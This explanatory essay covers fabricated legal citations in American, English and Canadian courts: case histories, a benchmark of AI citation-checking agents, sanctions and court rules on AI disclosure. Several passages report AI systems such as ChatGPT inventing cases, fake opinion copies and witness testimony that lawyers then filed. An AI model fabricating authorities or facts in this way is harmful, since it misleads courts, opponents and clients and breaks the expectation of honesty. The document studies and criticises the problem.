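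Nimat Shahid asked a Georgia trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband should not have been allowed to notify her of the suit by publishing a notice. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that do not exist. Shahid pointed this out on appeal. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and penalised the husband's lawyer. Eleven days later, a trial judge in Georgia's Fulton County Superior Court issued the *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (2025), which covers proposed orders as well as briefs.

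A dispute over a dog named Kyra shows, step by step, how an invented case can enter a court order. The California Court of Appeal's *In re the Domestic Partnership of Torres Campos and Munoz* (2026) traces the invented case, *Marriage of Twigg*, to an article on Reddit about pet custody. In the article, a blogger writing as "Sassafras Patterdale" described *Twigg* as a landmark California ruling on the emotional well-being of the parties. The citation given for it leads to a criminal appeal.

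A paralegal friend sent the article to Leslie Munoz, whose former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, wanted shared custody of Kyra. Munoz cited *Twigg* in a sworn declaration. Her cousin Roxanne Bonar, who represented her for free, cited *Twigg* and a second case, *Marriage of Teegarden*, in a letter to Torres's lawyer. A real *Marriage of Teegarden* exists, but it has a different citation and concerns a sick man's claim for spousal support. Torres's side replied to the declaration without questioning *Twigg*.

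Munoz won, and the court told Torres's lawyer to write up the ruling. Her draft order cited both cases as the legal basis for denying her own client's request, and the court commissioner who had heard the case signed it. Bonar then cited the two cases to the appeals court. When Torres's side finally objected that the cases were invented, Bonar called the objection "entirely unfounded". She supplied a decision date and two more citations for *Twigg*, all false, and defended the case by pointing out that the trial court had relied on it.

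Bonar later explained that she had assumed someone had already vetted the citations, because they were in the court's official record. She had no paid subscription to a research service. In *Citation Laundering* (2026), James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, uses the title phrase to describe how fake cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents. In Kyra's case, even the lawyer who had the most to gain from exposing the fake citations accepted them.

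The appeals court agreed with Torres that a judge who relies on fictional cases in a material part of a decision abuses the court's discretion. But it held that he had forfeited the point, because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected when the commissioner could still have corrected it. Unlike Shahid, who got a new hearing, Torres was left with an order that rests on two false authorities, which is much worse for a client than losing a fee award.

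Federal judges have issued defective rulings too. Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi each withdrew one in 2025. Bloomberg Government reported that AI hallucinations had led judges into errors, and that Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had criticized two of them for publishing faulty rulings. An opponent can challenge a false citation in a brief before the judge acts on it, but once one appears in a ruling, the parties can only ask the judge to correct it or appeal.

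### What software catches

Software could in principle check every citation in every brief. To test how well it does this, Liu and colleagues planted errors in real briefs. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and altered citations in half of the excerpts. To cite a non-existent case, they made up a reporter and a page. To alter a quotation, they swapped a word or two for synonyms, changing "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions", for example.

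The researchers added 300 statements of holdings written by older language models and checked each one against Westlaw. Only 42 were correct. The full set of 1,300 excerpts contains 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. They kept 390 excerpts for testing.

The researchers ran five models as agents. An agent is a program that lets a model choose one action after another, such as looking up a citation in CourtListener, reading an opinion or searching the web. Each agent kept a running note of which citations it had found correct or false and which it still had to resolve, and it had to finish within 30 steps. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent product.

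They measured recall, the share of false items that the software flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. An agent running the August 2025 version of GPT-5 had the best recall, at 84.4%. The same model without tools had a recall of 58.2%, so the ability to look things up made a large difference. But the agent's precision was only 40.8%, so about six in ten of its flags were wrong. Claude Code, running the 2026 model Opus 4.8, was more selective, with a recall of 62.8% and a precision of 76.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since, which may do better.

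Recall varied widely with the type of error:

| Type of error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name and citation do not match | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Altered quotation | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misstated holding | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The software is therefore best at catching errors that a person can also find quickly. The GPT-5 agent missed about one in six misstated holdings, and Claude Code missed about one in three.

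More than a third of the GPT-5 agent's misses came from running out of steps, and nearly another third came from faults such as stopping early or returning an answer in the wrong format. The agent looked up the same citation more than once in about 40% of the excerpts. Allowing more steps would help, but checking a full brief can be a much larger task. The typical excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 over 193 pages.

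The planted errors may also differ from those in real filings, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. But there is some evidence that the GPT-5 agent is useful in practice. Besides planted errors, it flagged more than ten mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs, including a citation to volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports that should have been to volume 567.

### Access to case law

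Part of the software's weakness comes from limited access to court opinions rather than from the models. American court opinions are in the public domain, but no single free service holds them all. PACER, the official system for federal court records, charges by the page, and commercial databases can charge up to $100 for a search. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it does not show whether a later court has overruled a decision. When Liu and colleagues looked up the roughly 28,000 different citations in the briefs they had collected, about a tenth were missing from CourtListener. Most of the missing citations used numbers that Westlaw or LexisNexis had assigned.

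A checker that relies on the free database CourtListener can judge a genuine citation to be fabricated because the case is missing from the database. The test excerpts included 132 genuine citations that could not be found in CourtListener. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, flagged 65.9% of them as false. The GPT-5 agent flagged 25%, confirmed 40 of the others by other means, such as finding another opinion that cited the same case, and left 33 undecided.

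Page numbers are even harder to get. They come from the layout of the commercial publishers' editions, and free copies often leave them out. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. This explains much of the low scores for wrong pages, and a more capable model would lack the same information.

People without a subscription, like Bonar, are in the same position. In Canada, by contrast, CanLII, a non-profit maintained by the law societies, gives free access to judgments from all courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore write that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII", but an American court cannot fairly expect that of everyone who files.

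### Why false alarms outnumber real ones

Precision depends on the share of citations that are false. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark are false, far more than in most briefs. When false citations are rarer, a larger share of the citations the same software flags are false alarms.

Claude Code's results allow a rough estimate of how often it flags genuine citations. If the test excerpts have the same mix as the full set, with 1,107 false citations and 3,392 genuine ones, and the software flags each citation at most once, then a recall of 62.8% means it would catch about 695 of the false ones. Since 76.1% of its flags were correct, it would raise about 913 flags in all. About 218 of those would fall on genuine citations, a false-alarm rate of about 6%.

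Now apply the same two rates to 1,000 citations from unchecked drafts by GPT-5.1 and the best GPT-4o model, which fabricated citations at the rates in the first column:

| Share of citations that are false | Caught | Missed | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.6% (the benchmark) | 155 | 92 | 49 | 76% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 41 | 24 | 60 | 41% |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 8 | 5 | 64 | 11% |

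At GPT-5.1's rate, most flagged citations are genuine. At GPT-4o's rate, a clerk would have to look up about nine flagged citations to find one that is false, and might reasonably stop taking the flags seriously. On the same assumptions, the GPT-5 agent would be even more tiring to use, because it would catch 55 of the false citations in the GPT-5.1 draft but wrongly flag about 370 genuine ones.

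The estimate is too pessimistic in one way, because the 6.57% covers only fabricated citations, which Claude Code finds more often than its overall recall suggests. If it caught 84% to 94% of them, it would find 55 to 61 instead of 41. But a real draft would also contain misquotations and misstated holdings, which Claude Code misses more often.

Even with these limits, the software can save time. A person who looks up the 101 flagged citations in the GPT-5.1 draft finds 41 errors, far more than they would find by checking 101 citations at random. Treating the other 899 as safe is risky, because about 24 of them are false.

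### Asking a second model

Mostafavi did ask other AI systems for a second opinion. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, Mixon concludes from the case that "AI cannot verify AI". That is too strong, since Liu's agents found most of the planted errors once they could look cases up. A second model can help even without a database, if a person resolves any disagreements between the models.

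Demir measured how much it helps, using the multiple-choice test in which some passages had no correct holding to choose. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six general-purpose models, chose a wrong holding for 18.4% of all the passages Demir set aside for comparing methods.

Demir then paired Gemini with pplx-decider, a Perplexity model that, like Jev, returns probabilities. The system accepted an option if both models chose it and otherwise sent the passage to a person. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% and added only about 1% to the computing cost. However, needless reviews, in which a passage went to a person although the correct holding was on the list, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

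In the remaining 9.4% of passages, both models made the same mistake. If their errors were unrelated, they would do this in fewer than about 5% of passages, because pplx-decider was wrong only about a quarter of the time and could have chosen a different wrong option. The models evidently err on the same passages, so a second model is less useful than a second independent reader. It would be even less useful to someone who, like Mostafavi, never reads the result.

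Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong citation does compared with a needless review. Demir scores each method as *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews, where *k* is the number of needless reviews that do as much harm as one wrong citation. The lowest score is best. Per 100 passages, Gemini alone scores 18.4*k* + 3.0, and the pair scores 9.4*k* + 12.7.

If *k* is 1, so that the two errors count equally, Gemini alone is slightly better, at 21.4 against 22.1 for the pair. The scores are equal when *k* is about 1.08, and the pair is better at any higher value. Almost any lawyer would put *k* well above 1. At *k* = 5, the pair scores 59.7 and Gemini alone scores 95.0.

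A higher *k* also justifies more caution than this pair shows. Demir tried a method in which the second model can veto an answer if the probability it gives that none of the holdings fits is above a threshold set by the user. At *k* = 10, the best method for most pairs of models reduced wrong citations to about 2% or less, but it sent more than half of the passages to a person, so people again did much of the reading that the software was meant to save them.

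Demir's values of *k* are only illustrations. Correct holdings were missing from 31% of passages in this test, and a lower rate would change the results. Demir would leave the choice of *k* to the lawyer or firm using the tool. But a filer will naturally give more weight to the risk to the firm and the client than to the hours that an opponent, a clerk and a judge may spend on a case that does not exist. The filer will therefore probably choose a lower *k* than a court would.

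## How courts punish false authority

Penalties are the main way courts make filers bear more of the burden that unchecked citations place on everyone else. In a typical American case, someone notices a false citation, the judge orders the lawyer to explain it, the lawyer answers, and the judge makes findings and chooses a penalty.

### From discovery to penalty

In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama completed these steps within eleven weeks of the first bad filing. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, had sued Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. In May 2025, Dunn's lawyers at the firm Butler Snow filed two motions about discovery, the required exchange of information before trial. Johnson's lawyers replied on 15 May that five of the citations appeared to be fabricated, possibly by AI.

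Judge Anna Manasco searched for each citation without success and the next day issued an order to show cause. Such an order tells lawyers what they seem to have done wrong and lets them explain why the court should not punish them. The Butler Snow lawyers had three days to answer in writing and had to appear at a hearing two days after that.

An order to show cause can also gather evidence. Judge Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tennessee*, describes one the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit sent to two lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli. They had to supply a copy of every authority in their briefs, highlight each passage they had quoted, name the author of each brief, state whether they had used AI, and explain how they had checked the citations. Requiring copies exposes invented cases unless the copies are invented too, as ChatGPT's were in *Mata*. Irion and Egli answered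 none of the questions and replied that the order was void because the clerk had signed it instead of a judge.

Dunn's lawyers did answer. Matthew Reeves, a partner, admitted that he had asked ChatGPT for cases on two points and added them to the drafts without checking them. William Cranford, who wrote and filed both motions, had corrected the grammar of Reeves's additions but did not usually check citations from his supervisors. William Lunsford, who led the practice group, never read the first motion and approved the second about fifteen minutes after receiving it. Butler Snow hired another firm, where 28 lawyers checked more than 2,400 citations in 330 of the team's earlier filings and found no other fabrications.

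Manasco released without sanctions two lawyers whose names were on the motions but who had played no part in them, and the firm, which had been warning its lawyers about AI since June 2023. She publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to send her order to the client, the opposing lawyers and the judge in every other case they were handling.

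### The fault each legal basis requires

A judge can punish a lawyer only on a recognised legal basis, and each basis requires a different degree of fault.

| Legal basis | Fault required | Typical penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | No reasonable inquiry before signing | Fine, opponent's legal fees, training |
| Rule 11, on the court's own initiative | No reasonable inquiry, and in some courts bad faith | Fine paid to the court, training |
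| Appellate Rule 38 | A frivolous appeal, even an unintended one | Opponent's legal fees, up to double costs |
| Inherent power | Bad faith or its equivalent | Any of the above, removal from the case, dismissal |
| Contempt | Usually, disobeying a court order | Fine or detention |
| Bar discipline | Breach of a professional rule | Reprimand, suspension, disbarment |

Federal trial courts usually punish false authority under Rule 11, which a lawyer can violate without meaning to deceive. According to Counsel Stack's text of the rule, an opponent who wants a penalty must first serve a separate motion on the filer, and may submit it to the court only if the filer does not withdraw or correct the paper within 21 days.

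A judge who acts without a motion does not have to offer those 21 days. Some courts therefore require more fault in such cases, which is why Castel had to find bad faith in *Mata*. Manasco's appeals court requires conduct "akin to contempt", which she read as not requiring deliberate wrongdoing.

The rule has gaps. Under *Rule 11*, as published by Justia, a judge cannot fine a client for a lawyer's unsupported legal arguments. A judge acting without a motion cannot impose a fine if the case settled before the order to show cause. The rule also exempts discovery motions, and both motions in *Johnson* were discovery motions. Judge Manasco considered this exemption a drafting accident, because the separate discovery rules gave her no way to punish a false statement of law. Alabama's duty of candour did not clearly apply either, because it forbids only knowing falsehoods and nobody on the team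 had known that the cases were invented.

The judge was left with inherent power, the authority that courts have because they could not function without it. In her circuit, recklessness alone is not enough to justify sanctions under that power. She found that Reeves's conduct was worse than reckless because he had ignored repeated warnings from courts and his own firm. She reached the same conclusion about Cranford and Lunsford because even a spot check would have exposed the problem. If a judge in her position found only ordinary carelessness, the court might be unable to punish the lawyer.

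Appeals courts rely on Rule 38, which does not require bad intent. Bush distinguished appeals that no argument could save from those in which a good argument may exist but the lawyers made frivolous ones instead. He placed *Whiting* in the second group. He reasoned that, under the principle of party presentation, judges must assess the arguments they receive and should not have to construct better ones to decide whether an appeal was frivolous.

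Rule 38 covers only fees and costs, so the Sixth Circuit also used its inherent power to fine Irion and Egli. To do so, it had to find that the lawyers had an improper motive, and it found one in their attempt to use the courts to force a result that the law did not allow. By that reasoning, almost any lawyer who relies on invented cases would have an improper motive. But the judges could also point to the lawyers' refusal to explain themselves, which is stronger evidence of bad faith.

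The Sixth Circuit judges could have held the two lawyers in contempt for defying the order, but thought the other penalties were enough. The judges could not suspend or disbar the lawyers, because only the court's chief judge can do that, and they sent him their opinion. State licensing authorities can take further action. In Colorado, a disciplinary judge suspended Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day, with 90 days to be served, according to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction*. Crabill had first blamed an intern for false citations that came from ChatGPT.

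### *Ayinde v. Haringey*

English judges can make a lawyer pay costs caused by negligence, even without finding bad faith. Ritchie (2025), in *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey*, dealt with a homeless man's claim against a London council in which his barrister had cited five non-existent cases. The judge ordered the barrister and the law centre that had instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. This was a wasted costs order under section 51(6) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, which ICLR's *R (Ayinde) v Haringey London Borough Council* (2025) lists. Such an order covers costs caused by a lawyer's improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct.

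At a hearing on 23 May 2025, two senior judges considered whether to start contempt proceedings, according to Kingsley Napley (2025), which represented the law centre for free. They heard the case with another in which a solicitor had relied on his client's AI-assisted research and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist.

In *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), the High Court treated contempt as a matter of dishonesty, so a lawyer is in contempt only if they know the material is false or have no honest belief that it is true. The judges decided that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but did not start any, partly because she was very junior. They referred her and the solicitors in both cases to their regulators, and warned other lawyers not to treat the decision against contempt proceedings as a precedent.

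English courts make negligent lawyers pay for the trouble they cause and reserve contempt for dishonest ones. In *Johnson*, by contrast, Judge Manasco had to describe carelessness as equivalent to bad faith before she could punish it.

### What raises or lowers a penalty

Rovini (2026) explains in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* that courts consider how many authorities are false, whether the lawyer also invented quotations, how much disruption followed and how the lawyer reacted. The lawyer's reaction often seems to matter most.

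*Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, is the clearest example. Joanne Couvrette sued her brothers for control of the family winery and $12 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. Her lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, filed three briefs in early 2025 that contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. The last brief cited six of those cases, and he filed it after the brothers' lawyers had pointed out two others.

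The brothers' lawyers served a Rule 11 motion on 7 May. Brigandi filed amended briefs 19 days later, within the 21 days Rule 11 allows for corrections. He deleted the invented cases but kept the statements of law they were supposed to support. In one passage he only removed the quotation marks from a fabricated quotation. Magistrate Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted "coverup", so the amended briefs did not protect Brigandi.

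Clarke calculated the fine at $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation, rates that the Oregon Court of Appeals had set nine days earlier in another case. The fine came to $15,500. He worried that a lawyer who knew the rates might decide to pay the fine, writing that "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living". He also made Brigandi and his local colleague, Timothy Murphy, pay $94,704.38 of the brothers' legal fees, for a total of $110,204.38. He dismissed Couvrette's claims with prejudice, so she cannot bring them again. Vaquill AI found no larger financial penalty among the American entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026.

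Lawyers who admit the problem early receive much lighter penalties. In *Green Building Initiative v. Peacock* (2025), before the same federal court, a firm promptly acknowledged two invented citations and took steps to remedy the problem. The court imposed no penalty, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles*. The Oregon Court of Appeals also reduced the penalty for a lawyer who gave a detailed explanation and adopted new office procedures, imposing $10,000 when its formula required at least $16,500.

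In *Whiting*, Bush counted more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact in the lawyers' briefs. Both men had a record of dishonesty toward courts. While the appeals were under way, a federal court suspended Irion for five years, and two of the appeals were challenges to earlier sanctions. The judges fined each man $15,000 and made them pay double costs and all of the other side's legal fees, which came to more than $30,000, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

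The number of invented cases does not reliably predict how much a lawyer must pay. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier* (2026), a New York foreclosure appeal described by Rovini, a lawyer cited at least 23 invented cases, more than half of them after the bank had complained. The court ordered him to pay $7,500 in all, far less than Clarke ordered Brigandi to pay for 15 invented cases. Most of the difference comes from legal fees, which depend on how long the opponent's lawyers spent on the matter and what they charge.

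Courts also disagree on whether a lawyer who was right about the law should receive a lighter sanction. Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the points in its two motions. Judge Manasco called that "a stroke of pure luck" and did not treat it as a reason for leniency. She reasoned that leniency would encourage lawyers to skip checking their citations whenever they felt confident about the law.

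A filing can also contain false facts. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined Stephen Aarons $5,000, held him in contempt and said it would refer him for discipline over a brief that included testimony from invented witnesses. Aarons, who was appealing a client's murder conviction, had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary", according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. The justices said he had shown no remorse and no concern for his client, while Aarons called the false testimony an honest mistake.

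### Colleagues and clients

The client in the New Mexico case, Oscar Renee Sandoval, is serving a life sentence. His appeal was still pending when the court punished Aarons, and a public defender had taken over the appeal one week earlier. Sandoval therefore kept his chance to appeal, though his new lawyer had to learn the case.

Couvrette lost far more than her lawyers did. Rule 11 prevented Clarke from fining her, but he dismissed her $12 million claim. He had unrebutted evidence that she had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself, and neither she nor Brigandi explained what had happened. Manasco spared Dunn, who knew nothing about the citations, and let him file corrected motions. Removing Dunn's lawyers did him little harm because the state had others ready. His new team had 30 days to prepare, and a client with less money might struggle to replace three lawyers in that time.

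Dismissal can also produce uneven results. In June 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition over false AI-generated citations but fined the other side $500 and let it resubmit its document, according to OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026).

Lawyers who did not write the false passages can be punished too. Murphy, the local lawyer in *Couvrette*, told reporters that he "did not write, review, research, sign or submit" the false citations. Judge Clarke made him pay 15% of the fees, or $14,205.66. Clarke accepted that local lawyers do not ordinarily have to verify the lead lawyer's citations, but said that the court's rules require them to do more than provide a licence number and a signature. Murphy had chosen not to supervise any of the work, although the court had warned the team about earlier rule violations.

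A more forgiving federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules with a brief that cited false authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, still took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Accepting blame seems to have protected him more than distance did Murphy.

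Firms usually share responsibility when their lawyers violate Rule 11. Butler Snow might have been liable on that basis, but the motions concerned discovery, which Rule 11 does not cover. Judge Manasco had to use her inherent power instead, so she considered only whether the firm itself had acted in bad faith.

A small penalty can count against a lawyer in another court more than a year later. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined T. Michael Morgan, of the injury firm Morgan & Morgan, $1,000 after the firm's in-house AI platform generated eight nonexistent cases for motions that Morgan had let colleagues file under his name. In May 2026 he asked to appear in a Massachusetts case, and Justice Kenneth Salinger refused. As Calvert recounts, Salinger wrote that Morgan had "made no showing that he has learned from his mistakes".

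### When courts decline to punish

Some courts only issue a reminder. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit decided *In re Romero*, a bankruptcy dispute over an interest rate, in July 2026. The debtor's lawyer reported false citations in the creditor's brief and asked the court to strike parts of it, but conceded that the citations had not materially affected the appeal. The majority issued only a "general reminder" to be careful, according to Credit Slips' *A Light Tap on the Wrist for AI Use Misuse?* (2026).

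Judge Hamilton dissented. He found "an astonishing number" of erroneous and invented citations, which he said made the court's work harder than it should have been. He thought sanctions like those in the court's other recent AI cases "would be appropriate here", according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*.

The two sides measured harm differently. The errors did not change the result, which supports a light response if the aim is to correct an injustice in the case. But the opponent and the judges still spent time on the errors, and the next opponent may not notice similar ones. Hamilton's view is more consistent with deterrence, because whether an unchecked citation affects the result depends largely on chance.

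Hamilton could point to the Seventh Circuit's decision six weeks earlier to sanction an immigration lawyer $5,000 for two briefs full of material fabricated by ChatGPT (Sawicki, 2026, *7th Circ. Fines Deported Migrant's Atty For ChatGPT Misuse*). In March, however, the court had only admonished a former chief immigration judge who cited two non-existent cases. She denied using AI, and the judges found her denial "plausible" (Bott, 2026, *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*). In May, a trial judge in Indiana relied on recent Seventh Circuit guidance to cut a recommended $7,500 sanction to $2,000 (Konnath, 2026, *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*). These differing outcomes make it hard for lawyers in the region to predict the penalty for a false citation.

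### Whether penalties deter

Both Manasco and Bush justified harsher penalties by saying that small fines had failed. A simple model illustrates their reasoning. Suppose checking a brief costs *C*, and a lawyer who skips the check has a probability *p* of receiving a penalty *S*. Checking is cheaper on average when *p* × *S* is greater than *C*, so the break-even probability is *C*/*S*.

Checking a brief with 15 citations costs $750 if each citation takes ten minutes of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. With a $5,000 penalty, as in *Mata*, checking pays only if the chance of being sanctioned is above 15%. With a $110,000 penalty, that threshold falls to 0.7%. Under Oregon's schedule of fines, a lawyer who files one invented case owes $500. That fine alone would not justify a $750 check even if the court caught every offender, which is why Clarke added legal fees.

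The probability *p* combines two things: the chance that the draft contains false authority, and the chance that a court notices and punishes it. An unchecked 15-citation draft from GPT-5.1 has about a 64% chance of containing an invented case, and one from the best GPT-4o model about 17%, if errors are independent. Dividing the break-even figure by these numbers shows how often courts would have to catch and punish offenders:

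| Penalty | Break-even chance of a sanction | Required rate of punishment, GPT-5.1 draft | Required rate of punishment, GPT-4o draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 75% | Over 100% | Over 100% |
| $5,000 | 15% | 23% | 88% |
| $15,000 | 5% | 8% | 29% |
| $110,000 | 0.7% | 1% | 4% |

Lawyers have less incentive to check a draft when the model that produced it is more accurate. If only 1% of drafts contained false authority, a $750 check would not be worth its cost to avoid a $5,000 penalty, even if courts punished every offender. With a $110,000 penalty, the check would be worthwhile only if courts punished more than two-thirds of offenders.

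The model leaves out consequences such as a referral to the bar, a lost client or a refusal like Morgan's. These may harm a lawyer more than the fine, so the true break-even chance is probably lower than in the table. The model also omits the benefits of checking, since a lawyer who reads the cases usually writes a better brief. On the other hand, the $110,000 in *Couvrette* followed repeated offences and an attempted cover-up, so a lawyer who plans to confess at once can expect to pay much less.

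Some lawyers can bill hourly clients for the time they spend checking. Others bear the cost themselves, as Brigandi presumably did because he represented Couvrette for free. A large fine may also deter less than its size suggests if the lawyer cannot or will not pay. Six months after Clarke's order, Brigandi still had not paid the $15,500, and the court ordered him to explain why it should not hold him in contempt.

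More importantly, the model holds only if lawyers know the risk. Aarons told Reuters that he had not understood how far AI could invent facts. No penalty is large enough to deter a lawyer who believes the chance of error is zero. Warnings and training might work better for such people, but Reeves had received plenty of warnings and seems to have trusted the output anyway, or not to have thought about it.

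Penalties do not appear to have solved the problem, judging by the number of known cases. EDRM's *When AI Policies Fail* (2025) reports at least 144 American cases at the time of Manasco's order in July 2025. By 18 February 2026, lawyers alone accounted for 239, and the Fifth Circuit (2026) wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". By 12 October, the number for lawyers had reached 587. In the federal courts, UIC Law Library counted 367 cases in all of 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026.

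These counts cannot show that penalties have no effect, because AI use and detection rose over the same period. Courts may also be raising penalties because they see more cases. A better test would check random samples of filings for false authority before and after a well-publicised penalty, and compare the change with that in courts that had no similar penalty.

Repeat offenders provide narrower evidence, because these lawyers certainly knew they had been caught. Brigandi cited more invented cases after his opponents identified the first two, as did the lawyer in *LeTennier*. Wilson, the plaintiff's lawyer in *Withers*, cited invented cases again two months after apologising to a judge. But these cases provide little evidence about lawyers who started checking after one warning, because nobody records those lawyers' later filings.

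Under the model, courts could also raise the chance of punishment instead of the amount. Doubling either has the same effect on *p* × *S*, and a higher chance of detection would also catch more errors before a judge relies on them. Awards of legal fees may raise both, because they increase the penalty and repay opponents for looking for errors. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals chose a fee award over a fine. It made the lawyers who had cited fabricated authority pay the $8,044.25 that their opponent had spent responding to it, and let the appeal continue.

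## Rules on disclosing, certifying and restricting AI use

Penalties apply only after false authority has been filed and discovered. Many courts have also written rules that apply earlier, while filers are preparing their documents. Disclosure rules require filers to state whether they used AI, and certification rules require them to state that they have checked the contents. Some courts bar AI from certain documents, mainly witness evidence. Others add no requirements and remind filers of their existing duties.

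### The first orders

Judge Brantley Starr of the federal trial court for the Northern District of Texas issued the first widely reported order on AI use in late May 2023, a few days after Schwartz acknowledged using ChatGPT in *Mata*. Lawyers in Starr's cases had to file a certificate promising either that no part of their filings would come from generative AI or that a human would check any AI-drafted language against "print reporters or traditional legal databases". The certificate covered future filings, so a judge reading a later brief could not tell from the certificate whether anyone had checked that brief.

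In November 2023, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed requiring a similar certificate for each brief. Filers would have certified either that they had used no generative AI or that a person had reviewed all generated text for accuracy. Lawyers objected that existing rules already covered the problem. The court dropped the plan in June 2024 and warned that "I used AI" would not excuse conduct it could otherwise punish.

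### Disclosing AI use

Canada's Federal Court, which hears immigration, patent and other federal cases, has one of the clearest disclosure rules. Under a notice issued in December 2023 and revised in May 2024, anyone who files a document containing AI-generated content must declare this in its first paragraph. Filers need no declaration if AI only suggested changes that a person then considered and made by hand. The court also promised that a declaration alone would not count against the filer.

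A judge learns from such a declaration that the filer used an AI tool, but not whether the filing is accurate. A lawyer would write the same words whether they had read all of the cited cases or none. The declaration can still help a busy court decide which filings to check first, as long as few of them include one.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of AI-assisted filings and no others contain false authority, and that everyone declares AI use honestly. If 100 of 1,000 filings involve AI, a clerk can find all five bad filings by checking only those 100. If 900 involve AI, the clerk must check 900 to find all 45 bad ones, so the declarations save only a tenth of the work. In general, if *u* is the share of filings that involve AI, a declared filing is 1/*u* times as likely to contain false authority as a filing picked at random. That factor is 10 when *u* is 10%, but only 1.1 when *u* is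 90%. American law firms may already be close to the second situation, since nearly all the summer associates in the survey Hicks cites used AI at work, though not always for court filings.

Not all filers are honest about using AI, and a lawyer who skipped the checks has more reason to hide it than one who did them. If careless lawyers don't disclose their AI use, a clerk who concentrates on the declared filings will be reading the work of the more careful lawyers.

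Filers also need to know what counts as AI use. Word processors, search engines and legal databases now include AI features, and a rule that covered all of them would require a declaration on nearly every document. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report from the body that advises on civil justice in England and Wales, would exempt uses such as transcription and spell checking. This would reduce the number of declarations, but someone would have to decide whether each new feature is exempt.

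### Certifying that the contents are accurate

Certification rules avoid some of these difficulties because they concern the finished document. On 26 June 2026 the Supreme Court of Texas, which makes the state's procedural rules, published a detailed example, *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026). Anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, would promise that they have read it and checked that it is accurate, and in particular that no citation, quotation or holding in it is invented. The official comment gives AI as the main reason for the change, but adds that accuracy matters "regardless of whether artificial intelligence was used". A judge who found an invented case would therefore not need to establish which software, if any, had produced it.

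The justices took comments until 1 September and expected the amendments to take effect on 1 October. The Supreme Court of Texas (2026) lists no final version among the orders it had released by 22 September, and Demir still described the change as a proposal after 1 October.

The *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* (2026) of the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, has been in force since 18 February. It requires filers to ensure that any portion AI has produced or modified "has been verified as accurate by a person responsible for the document". Unlike the Texas proposal, the rule applies only when a filer has used generative AI, so a lawyer who copied an invented case from a website, as happened with *Twigg* in the dispute over the dog Kyra, could argue that it did not apply. The penalties include treating the affected issue as waived, so a defendant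 appealing a conviction could lose an argument because a lawyer failed to check.

Presiding Judge Gary Lumpkin agreed with the new rule but wrote separately to point out that a lawyer's signature already certifies that every citation and quotation is correct. This is the main objection to certification rules. A lawyer who signs a brief without reading the cases has already certified something falsely and may do so again just as easily. There is little reason to think that an additional certification would have made Peter LoDuca look up the cases in *Mata*.

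One reply is that the extra sentence gives notice. Many self-represented litigants have never read Rule 11 and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. A form that mentions fabricated citations warns them when they file, while they can still look the cases up. Some lawyers, such as Stephen Aarons in New Mexico, also seem to need the warning.

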